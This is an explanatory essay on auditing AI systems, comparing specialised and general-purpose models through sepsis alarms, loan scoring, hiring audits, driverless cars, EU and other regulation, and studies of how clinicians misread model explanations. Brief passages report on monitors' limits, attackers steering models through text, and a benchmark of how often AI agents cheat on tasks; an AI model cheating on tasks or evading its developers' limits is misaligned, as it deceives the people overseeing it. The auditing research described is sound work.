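A monitor's usefulness depends heavily on its error rates. Suppose a bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and the monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, only nine of them real, and miss one dangerous action. That might be acceptable if a second system can quickly sort through the alarms, but few banks would rely on the monitor alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

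An alarm also gives no reason that a customer could use. If the monitor stopped an agent from approving a loan, the bank would know that something looked wrong inside the model, but the applicant still wouldn't know why the loan was stopped.

### Building in steps that people can read

Yang thinks tools applied from outside will always fall short, because they can explain a mistake but not prevent it. He cites a study by Basu and colleagues in which language models represented the right answer internally but gave a wrong one, and steering could not reliably fix this.

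Yang proposes building models with several readable checkpoints between input and output. Each checkpoint must hold something people understand without a separate tool, and the rest of the computation must depend on that content. In his example, an agent that handles refund requests has a checkpoint for the amount, so staff can inspect or change it before any money moves.

A lender could use the same design. A neural network would read an applicant's letters and bank statements and fill in "missed payments: 2", and the next stage would use only that entry. A loan officer could change the 2 to a 0 and see whether the decision changed, much as they could with a scorecard. The officer would still not know how the network arrived at 2, because Yang's design leaves everything between the checkpoints opaque.

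He does so deliberately, arguing that making the whole network readable would give each concept its own direction and greatly reduce the number of concepts the network could store. His argument assumes that large models depend heavily on superposition, which Cammarata's results call into question. Yang offers no experiments, so nobody yet knows how much ability a large model would lose by having checkpoints.

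The biggest obstacle is deciding what the checkpoints should contain. Experts can list the concepts and rules for refunds or loans, but nobody has managed to do this for everything a general-purpose model can do. Yang illustrates the difficulty with Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge as rules. Most existing models of this type have a small neural network and work on one task. Yang hopes to merge the rule systems that already exist in different fields into one large enough for a language model, but for now this way of making a model readable works best for narrow tasks.

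## Are specialised systems easier to audit?

Auditors can test a model against real outcomes without tracing how it works, as the audit of Epic's sepsis model showed. This testing is much easier when the model's task is narrow, but auditors may still lack the records they need, and nobody may act on the results.

### Why one task is easier to test

Developers of a single-task model usually set aside some records before training, then check the finished model's predictions against the known outcomes in those records. According to Wang and colleagues, whose paper compares the regulation of task-specific and general-purpose AI, such tests have three useful properties:

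- They are targeted. The readmission score exists to predict who will return to hospital within 30 days, so the evaluator knows what to measure.
- They are well scoped. The evaluator can define which inputs the model will receive and what the hospital will use it for.
- They are reproducible. A second evaluator with the same records and the same measure should get the same result.

Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model lacks all three. Its developers trained it to predict text, which isn't what its users want, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that don't resemble real work. It also has too many uses to test them all, and each carries different risks. A model might discriminate when assessing loans, invent cases when drafting legal documents, and produce unsuitable material when writing for children. Finally, performance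 depends heavily on the prompt and on any further training, so two evaluators can get very different results from the same model.

For a small enough model, an auditor can test every possible input. If the readmission score used ten yes-or-no variables, there would be only 1,024 combinations. A page of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has more than 10^2,000 possible versions. Some models with a narrow purpose also have too many possible inputs to test. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^3,010 versions, so nobody could test a tumour detector on every image. But the detector's likely inputs are still easy to describe and collect, because they are scans from the hospital's own machines.

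### Comparing approval rates

Suppose a bank approves 40% of men's loan applications and 28% of women's. An auditor can divide the lower rate by the higher one:

28% / 40% = 0.70

This bank's ratio is below 0.80, which is a sign of possible discrimination under the four-fifths rule, a common benchmark from US employment guidelines.

The size of the sample matters too. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if the bank treated both groups alike, but with 1,000 in each it would practically never happen. The ratio can also hide large differences when most applicants are approved. Approval rates of 95% and 80% give a ratio of 0.84, which passes, although the second group is refused four times as often. The auditor still doesn't know why the rates differ, or whether the difference reflects how likely people are to repay.

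The calculation needs only the decisions and each applicant's group, so it would work just as well if a language model made them. The test is targeted because the bank either approves a loan or doesn't. A chatbot that helps people write their applications has no approval rate. It might give one group worse advice or a colder tone, and the auditor would have to invent a way to measure each.

### No failures in 3,000 cases

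Now suppose an auditor tests a system on 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is

(1 − p)^3000

If a system fails on 0.1% of cases, the chance that it passes all 3,000 cases in a test is about 5%. The chance is even lower at higher failure rates, so an auditor who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases tested without a failure, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 cases.

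This reasoning holds only if the test cases resemble real use. A bank can approximate this by drawing test cases at random from last year's applications, though it will know the outcomes only for people who received a loan. For a chatbot, the auditor would need a random sample of the questions people will ask, and usually only the provider has records of past questions. Suppose all 3,000 test questions were about drug doses, which make up 90% of real questions, and the chatbot gets 5% of the rest wrong. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the limit the auditor calculated.

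The work also grows with the number of uses. If a hospital's chatbot handles 50 kinds of question, the same assurance for each kind would take 150,000 cases. At five minutes per answer, experts would need 12,500 hours to mark them. A bank doesn't need experts to mark its loans, because borrowers either repay or default.

Testing random cases also reveals little about how a system responds to people who are trying to make it fail. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the more text a model accepts, the more room an attacker has to steer it into behaviour its developers tried to prevent. A loan applicant can lie about their income on a form, but can't use the form to give a scorecard new instructions.

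### Giving a general-purpose model one job

A bank that adapts a general-purpose model to one prediction may not get the benefits of a narrow task. Wang and colleagues still count the adapted model as general-purpose because it keeps the broad abilities it started with. The original developer may have built it without knowing what the bank would use it for, and the bank may not know how it was built.

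This is a sensible reason to look for problems outside the intended task, especially since narrow fine-tuning made GPT-4o misbehave in unrelated conversations. But it doesn't make the intended task harder to test. If the bank's system accepts a fixed form and returns only a probability of default, an auditor can compare its predictions with repayments exactly as they would for a scorecard. The three properties depend more on the task and the interface than on how the developers trained the model. If the bank also lets customers type questions, the system loses much of what made it easier to audit.

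Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared two ways of sorting film reviews, news stories and encyclopedia entries into fixed categories. One was to fine-tune small text encoders, such as BERT, for each job. The other was to give a general language model (GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5) a prompt listing the categories. The encoders were about as accurate as the language models, and often more so, and were ten to a hundred times cheaper and faster. Both language models are now well behind the best available, so the accuracy comparison may be out of date.

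Valdes Gonzalez also argues that the encoders are easier to audit. A company can keep an encoder's exact parameters and settings, so it can reproduce an old decision or go back to an earlier version, whereas a provider can change a hosted language model without the customer's agreement. An encoder also gives a probability for every category, so an auditor can check whether, for example, predictions with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Hosted models often return only the category, or a measure that isn't comparable between versions.

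These arguments are reasonable, but the study measured accuracy, speed and cost, and did not include an audit. As with the astronomy models, the advantages come from access to the model's parameters, not from narrow training.

### Auditing a sepsis alarm

Epic's sepsis model should be ideal for auditing, because it has one task and hospitals record who develops sepsis. Outside researchers found that the first version performed worse than Epic had reported. An earlier study, cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that at the usual alarm setting it caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alarms were false.

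However, the target was less obvious than Wang and colleagues' argument suggests, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. An auditor can check whether it raised the alarm at any point before a patient developed sepsis, or whether each alarm was followed by sepsis within a few hours. Wong and colleagues ran both checks on the second version, using the same alarm settings. The ranges cover their four health systems.

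| Method of counting | AUROC | Alarms followed by sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Once per hospital stay | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Every score, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 3–5% |
| Every score, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 2–4% |

Another study of the second version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even larger gap. The AUROC was 0.86 per hospital stay but 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A manager who wants to identify at-risk patients might prefer the first figure, but a nurse responding to each alert would care much more about the second.

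An auditor also has to decide which patients to count. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores vary a lot. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

A correct alarm doesn't help if the doctors already know about the problem. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Wong and colleagues therefore checked how well the second version performed before staff first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and correct alarms typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff acted.

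An audit at one hospital may not apply to another. To catch 60% of cases, one site had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each of the four sites had also fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so they weren't using quite the same model.

Wong and colleagues ran the first version silently alongside the second, which did better at every site. Yet Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first. By then, three years after the second version's release, 731 hospitals were using it, and no outside test of it across several health systems had been published. The records made a good audit possible, but hospitals bought the model without waiting for one, and many kept the older version after audits found that it performed poorly.

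### Hiring tools in New York

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent audit of some automated tools that employers use to screen candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same kind of ratio as in the loan example. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law doesn't require the tool to reach 0.80 or any other minimum ratio.

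The calculation is simple, but few employers published one. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Someone outside the company can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that doesn't use such a tool.

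In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of these audits and found that auditors also struggled to get the data they needed from employers and software vendors. An employer may hold the records of hiring decisions while the vendor holds the scores.

The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. These difficulties would have arisen just as easily with a ten-variable score, because none of them came from the complexity of the software.

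### Driverless cars and AI agents

Waymo's driving system is far more complicated than a hiring score, but it has one job and its results are well documented. Injury crashes are fairly easy to identify, and the number per mile can be compared with that of human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been. Researchers and regulators can check this kind of claim against crash reports without knowing how the software recognises a pedestrian.

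The average can still hide serious weaknesses. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. If such closures made up one mile in 100,000, the cars would have driven through only 2,700 miles of them in 270 million miles. Even a crash every 100 miles there would add only 27 crashes to the record, or one for every ten million miles driven. An auditor therefore has to think of unusual situations in advance and test them separately.

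For general-purpose agents, nearly all testing is like this. An agent might edit a spreadsheet one minute and book a flight the next, and there is no unit like the mile for comparing the risks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

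A gap that large is useful to anyone choosing between the two. But the 0.8% isn't an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in ordinary use, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and real users choose different tasks. Repeating the same scenarios many times doesn't help much. If an agent never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from all the kinds of work it does, it might still cheat in up to 11% of all such scenarios, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 cases. Drawing scenarios that way would also require a list of all those kinds of work, which nobody has.

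### Access is a separate question

A narrow, simple model can still be secret, like the first version of Epic's sepsis model, while an outsider can download some very broad ones. Access and simplicity help an auditor in different ways:

| | Parameters public | Parameters secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple formula** | Published risk score: anyone can read and test it | Epic's first sepsis model: hospitals can test it on their own patients |
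| **Large network** | GPT-OSS 120B: anyone can test it and inspect its activations | GPT-5.5: outsiders can submit questions and see answers |

An auditor checking how well a model predicts sepsis would be better off with Epic's secret model and good patient records than with the parameters of GPT-OSS 120B and no records. But an auditor who suspects that a developer has hidden something in a model would want the parameters. Secrecy is most damaging when the company also controls the evidence about outcomes. It was less of a problem with COMPAS because ProPublica could compare the tool's scores with public arrest records.

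General-purpose products can also be harder to audit because several companies may each control a part. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then responds as if there were a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about an employee who was only momentarily stressed.

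Someone who tested only the language model might find nothing wrong, since it responded reasonably to its input, and someone who tested only the finished chatbot would see the bad result but not which part caused it. Neumann and Singh therefore want audits to follow the whole chain. They note that an open model doesn't solve the problem, because the database, filters and instructions around it may still be secret.

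Wang and colleagues think responsibility is usually clearer for task-specific systems, whose developers know the final use and often work with the customer. Once someone has fine-tuned a general-purpose model and built it into a product, a court may struggle to separate the original developer's mistakes from the customer's. A narrow system can have the same problem on a smaller scale, as with the hiring tools, when the employer and the vendor each hold half of the data.

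### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that high-risk uses include hiring and credit assessment. Companies that provide systems for these uses must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other things. Developers of general-purpose models must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks.

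The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. These are the current dates, which FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also sets out:

| What the duties cover | When they apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | From release |
| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 |
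| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself one, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system that is already on the market when the requirements start to apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system for years without meeting the requirements. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

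The Act doesn't require an outside audit for most of these uses. A company that provides a credit-scoring system can assess its own compliance, whereas some biometric systems and medical devices need an outside assessor. The 2026 regulation lists the kinds of AI that these assessors can apply for approval to assess. It divides machine learning other than generative and general-purpose AI into five categories, such as systems that process images and systems that process text. All generative systems, including those based on general-purpose models, share a single category. An assessor's approval for a category will therefore be weaker evidence of relevant experience when the product is a general-purpose chatbot.

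In one respect, auditors may get better access to general-purpose systems. The EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Under the 2026 regulation, the Office can order a company to provide access to such a system and explain it, and can appoint independent auditors to help. If the company refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

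### Does the Act punish specialisation?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, and they blame lobbying by the companies that make large models. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on a patient's eye.

But the high-risk duties depend on how a system is used. A bank that assesses borrowers with a general-purpose language model has to meet the same requirements as one that uses a scorecard. Wang and colleagues favour this approach because the harm comes from the application rather than the type of model. They argue that rules aimed at general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

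The complaint is still partly justified. A company can sell a general-purpose model that it didn't design for credit assessment and leave most of the high-risk duties to a bank that uses it for that purpose. Wang and colleagues point out that a customer who changes a system's purpose can legally become its provider. The bank would then have to document and test the system without having built its most important part. The maker of a specialised credit-scoring system takes on these duties itself. Under the current timetable, however, the specialised maker has an advantage, because the duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and those for credit scoring won't apply until December 2027.

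The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also favours specialised models more than the complaint suggests. The European Commission's guidelines treat the computing power used to train a model as a first indication that it is general-purpose. But according to the law firm Freshfields, a model that can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count as general-purpose, however much computing power its training used.

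Companies that adapt a general-purpose model rarely take on its developer's duties either. The Stack reports that they do so only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the resources that went into training the original. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on 100 million tokens, and the original was trained on 15 trillion. If each token takes about the same amount of computing, the bank has used 1/150,000 of the computing that went into the original. It would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens to pass the threshold.

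### Medical devices and banks

US rules for medical devices depend on the intended use, which suits single-task models. The developer of a tumour detector tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what the software is for and which patients it covers. The evidence has to support that claim, often by showing that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. A developer that intends to retrain the model can submit a plan in advance that describes the changes and how it will test them. A general chatbot usually isn't a medical device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms, because its developer doesn't sell it for diagnosis.

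American law also gives developers of some medical software an incentive to make it understandable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a tool that makes recommendations to doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if the doctors can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The ten-variable risk score might qualify, since a doctor can see the variables and redo the sum. The tumour detector can't, however good its explanations are, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.

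From 1 May 2027, Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will apply one set of rules to every kind of model. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) tells banks and insurers to give each model a risk rating. The rating depends on factors such as how much money is at stake, how complex and autonomous the model is, and how it affects customers. Models rated as higher risk need more thorough reviews, more documentation and more senior approval. The reviewers must be independent of the developers, but they can work for the same bank.

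The rating doesn't depend directly on whether a model is narrow. A simple scorecard that decides most of a bank's mortgage applications could deserve a closer review than a large language model that summarises internal meetings. OSFI's *Backgrounder* adds that the guideline doesn't prohibit any type of model. How explainable a model must be also varies with its purpose and its effect on customers. A bank can approve a model with known weaknesses if other safeguards are in place.

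A narrow model still has a practical advantage under these rules. The bank has to define each model's purpose, record its approved uses and check that staff keep to them. This is straightforward for a mortgage scorecard, which can only score mortgage applications. With a general-purpose model, the bank would have to watch for unapproved uses, such as mortgage staff asking it which applicants to turn down.

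## Why do people misread explanations of specialised models?

People can misread an explanation even when it is faithful and the model behind it is simple. Banks and hospitals usually hope that explanations will help their staff follow a model's good advice and reject its bad advice. Researchers have tested this with lay people, data scientists and clinicians, and the explanations rarely helped them catch a model's mistakes.

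### One bedroom and three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum. One version used two variables, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other kept those weights and added six more variables. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so any systematic difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

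In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model. Those who saw the weights of the two-variable model guessed its predictions best, so in that sense they understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

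The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and made no adjustment for the odd combination. People who could see the weight for bathrooms stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't see any weights, even though seeing it should have helped them notice the problem. The same thing happened with 750 new participants when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical US levels.

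Two changes to the experiment removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights. In the third experiment, participants estimated every apartment's price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes as well as the others did. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference among those who saw it.

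Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself. The results for the eight-variable model fit this explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate estimates. One weight may also have confused them because it lowered the predicted price for each additional room, to compensate for the overlap between the total number of rooms and the number of bedrooms.

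The weights were very useful to the researchers, who chose the three-bathroom apartment after seeing in the formula that bathrooms counted for too much. The doctors who found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model were also examining the model itself. Someone who prices apartments or treats patients has to decide one case after another, which is a different job from examining the model.

### What does a score of +1.1 mean?

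Even data scientists can miss problems in a model while feeling confident that they understand its explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 of them explore a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six worked with the graphs of an additive model, and five with SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, such as badly filled-in missing values. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

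The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on the graph for a single prediction measured, and only 1.9% could for the graph of a single variable. About half didn't understand the scores at all and often took them for the model's predictions.

The scores were in log-odds, as in the loan example, and log-odds are hard to convert to probabilities in one's head. In that example, missed payments added 1.1 to the applicant's score and raised the probability of default from 15% to 35%. For a much safer applicant with a score of −5, the same 1.1 would raise the probability from 0.7% to 2%. A loan officer who read 1.1 as a fixed number of percentage points would be wrong about both applicants.

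People who used the additive model read its graphs more accurately than people who used SHAP, and found the work less demanding. This supports Rudin's preference for models that need no separate explanation, although the two groups looked at different models with similar accuracy.

Some of the 197 participants saw scrambled explanations, in which the least important variables appeared to be the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across all the groups, about two thirds leaned towards deploying the model. Participants with more machine learning experience tended to read the graphs better and be more reluctant to deploy it.

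### Inventing a reason

For one of the planted problems, Kaur and colleagues changed the age of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average in the data. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds. Only four of the 11 data scientists they observed found this suspicious. Another said they didn't know why 38 had such a positive influence, but "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

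In the survey, another data scientist approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. The graph showed only a correlation, and the participant assumed that inheritance explained it.

These are individual comments, so they don't show how common the mistake is, but it could matter a lot in practice. The graphs show only what the model does with each variable. A doctor who misread the asthma graph this way would conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. A borrower might see that a long credit history lowers the score and conclude that it makes people repay.

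### A plausible picture of a bad diagnosis

The largest of these experiments with clinicians tested whether they could use image explanations to spot a biased model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw predictions from both a standard model and one the researchers had deliberately biased, and about half also saw image explanations. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%.

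| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little or not at all. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done better without the model.

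According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the bias openly by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a heat map shows only which parts of an image the model is sensitive to. Clinicians had to work out for themselves what the model was responding to there and whether that was a good reason for the diagnosis. A coloured patch on a chest X-ray can look convincing just because people expect to find pneumonia in the chest.

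Later studies of medical images also found that predictions help more than explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the further gain was not significant. The review found a low risk of bias in only eight of its studies, about 16%.

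A better kind of picture might help more. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used a network that estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of its training images, the same kind of design as the bird classifier that Rudin recommends. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from 65 images at each of three stages.

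| What clinicians saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days |
| Image and prediction | 15.7 days |
| Image, prediction and explanation | 14.3 days |

The final improvement could easily be due to chance with only ten participants. Some of them did worse with explanations, and neither their experience nor their prior opinions of AI predicted who would. Those who said the explanations had helped did tend to improve, so these clinicians had some insight into their own performance. But the network's own average error was 9.4 days, so they would have done better still by copying it. (Estimating fetal age by eye is not part of their training.)

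### Trust that rises with wrong advice too

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of easy-to-read explanations. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. A single-task neural network gave them correct advice on ten photographs and wrong advice on two. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a general-purpose model.

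| Explanation | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanations that helped most when the network was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. People followed the network more but got no better at judging when to follow it. When its prediction was correct, they even trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* says that researchers call this the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice.

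The network, not GPT-4V, had made the diagnosis. When the network mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote an argument for melanoma, citing, for example, a mismatch between the two halves of the mole. Such a text can describe the photograph reasonably well without faithfully explaining the network. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious wording might do less harm.

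*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a weaker version of the same pattern. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that almost every type of explanation has affected how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

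Explanations don't always raise trust, however. Nicolson and colleagues found that explanations made clinicians slightly more confident in their own estimates but didn't significantly change their trust in the model. A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that clear and clinically relevant explanations could raise clinicians' trust, confusing or demanding ones could lower it, and some had no effect.

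Higher trust is a poor measure of an explanation's success. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a heart-rhythm model whose developers showed SHAP-based reports to 12 cardiologists. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, which the developers called strong validation. But the cardiologists might have said the same about reports on wrong predictions. Colin and colleagues found that people can be most confident about the image features they understand least.

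### Two extra seconds

Clinicians may also misread explanations because they spend little time on them. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, clinicians spent an average of 17.2 seconds on each image when they saw only the prediction and 19.6 seconds when they also saw the explanation. That difference was not significant, and about two extra seconds is hardly enough to compare several parts of a scan with other scans.

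*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulated cases. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they apparently noticed that something was wrong. But they didn't look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, even though that is when an explanation should be most useful. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were also didn't match how much they looked at them.

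Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* considered the fuller explanations too slow for routine use. In *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of hospital staff's views, one doctor said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works." That's a sensible attitude if someone else has tested the algorithm properly. These findings don't prove that lack of time causes mistakes. Researchers could test that by giving some clinicians more time than others.

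### Knowing medicine, statistics or neither

A surgeon who misreads a SHAP plot may understand the patient's illness well but lack the statistical knowledge to read the plot. Translating it into medical language can fill that gap. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will need blood during an operation. "Haemoglobin: +0.6" means little to most surgeons, but they will immediately understand "the patient is anaemic and can't safely lose much blood".

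*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this kind of translation on 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with a SHAP plot or the result alone. The study measured acceptance, though, so the clinical wording may have made bad advice more acceptable too.

Showing doctors a model's weights may not help them much, even when the model is a simple formula. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) describes research on QCancer, a formula that estimates cancer risk for British general practitioners (GPs). Seeing its estimate changed how inclined GPs were to refer a patient in 26% of cases and reversed their decision in 3%. The changed decisions were more consistent with clinical guidelines. But in a follow-up study, a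 chart of the formula's weights didn't make GPs trust it or use it more. The heart specialists had a related problem with SHAP, which was their favourite of three kinds of explanation although its units were unclear to them.

Telling a patient who knows neither medicine nor statistics that they are anaemic replaces one unfamiliar term with another, and the patient cannot check whether anaemia is a good reason for the recommendation. A loan applicant has similar trouble with "high revolving utilisation", which a loan officer would recognise as high use of credit cards. Better wording can remove the unfamiliar terms, but a person who understands every word may still be unable to judge the reasoning.

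Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this ability to judge matters. They gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming skin diseases from photographs without a list of options. Wrong AI advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

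The physicians' resistance to wrong advice is weaker evidence that expertise helps than it seems. Without AI, they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly make them worse. With AI, this rose to about 33%, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases. They evidently also ignored much of its correct advice, or listed it second or third. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

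Expertise can also mislead people about explanations. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Han and colleagues in which experts trusted explanations that agreed with what they already knew, while lay people's trust depended on how faithful the explanation was. Suppose the hospital's tumour detector relies on a mark left by the scanner. A radiologist might prefer a heat map centred on the tumour to one centred on the mark, although only the second would faithfully show what the detector relies on.

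These experiments tested lay people, data scientists and clinicians, so they give only indirect evidence about loan officers, caseworkers and judges. Loan officers have the same gap in statistical knowledge as many doctors, but they may not find out for years whether a borrower defaults, and they never find out whether someone they turned down would have repaid. They therefore have fewer chances to learn when a model's explanations are misleading.

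### When explanations improve decisions

Some experiments did find that explanations helped. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found a benefit for physicians who don't specialise in reading X-rays. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions about sore throats in remote appointments.

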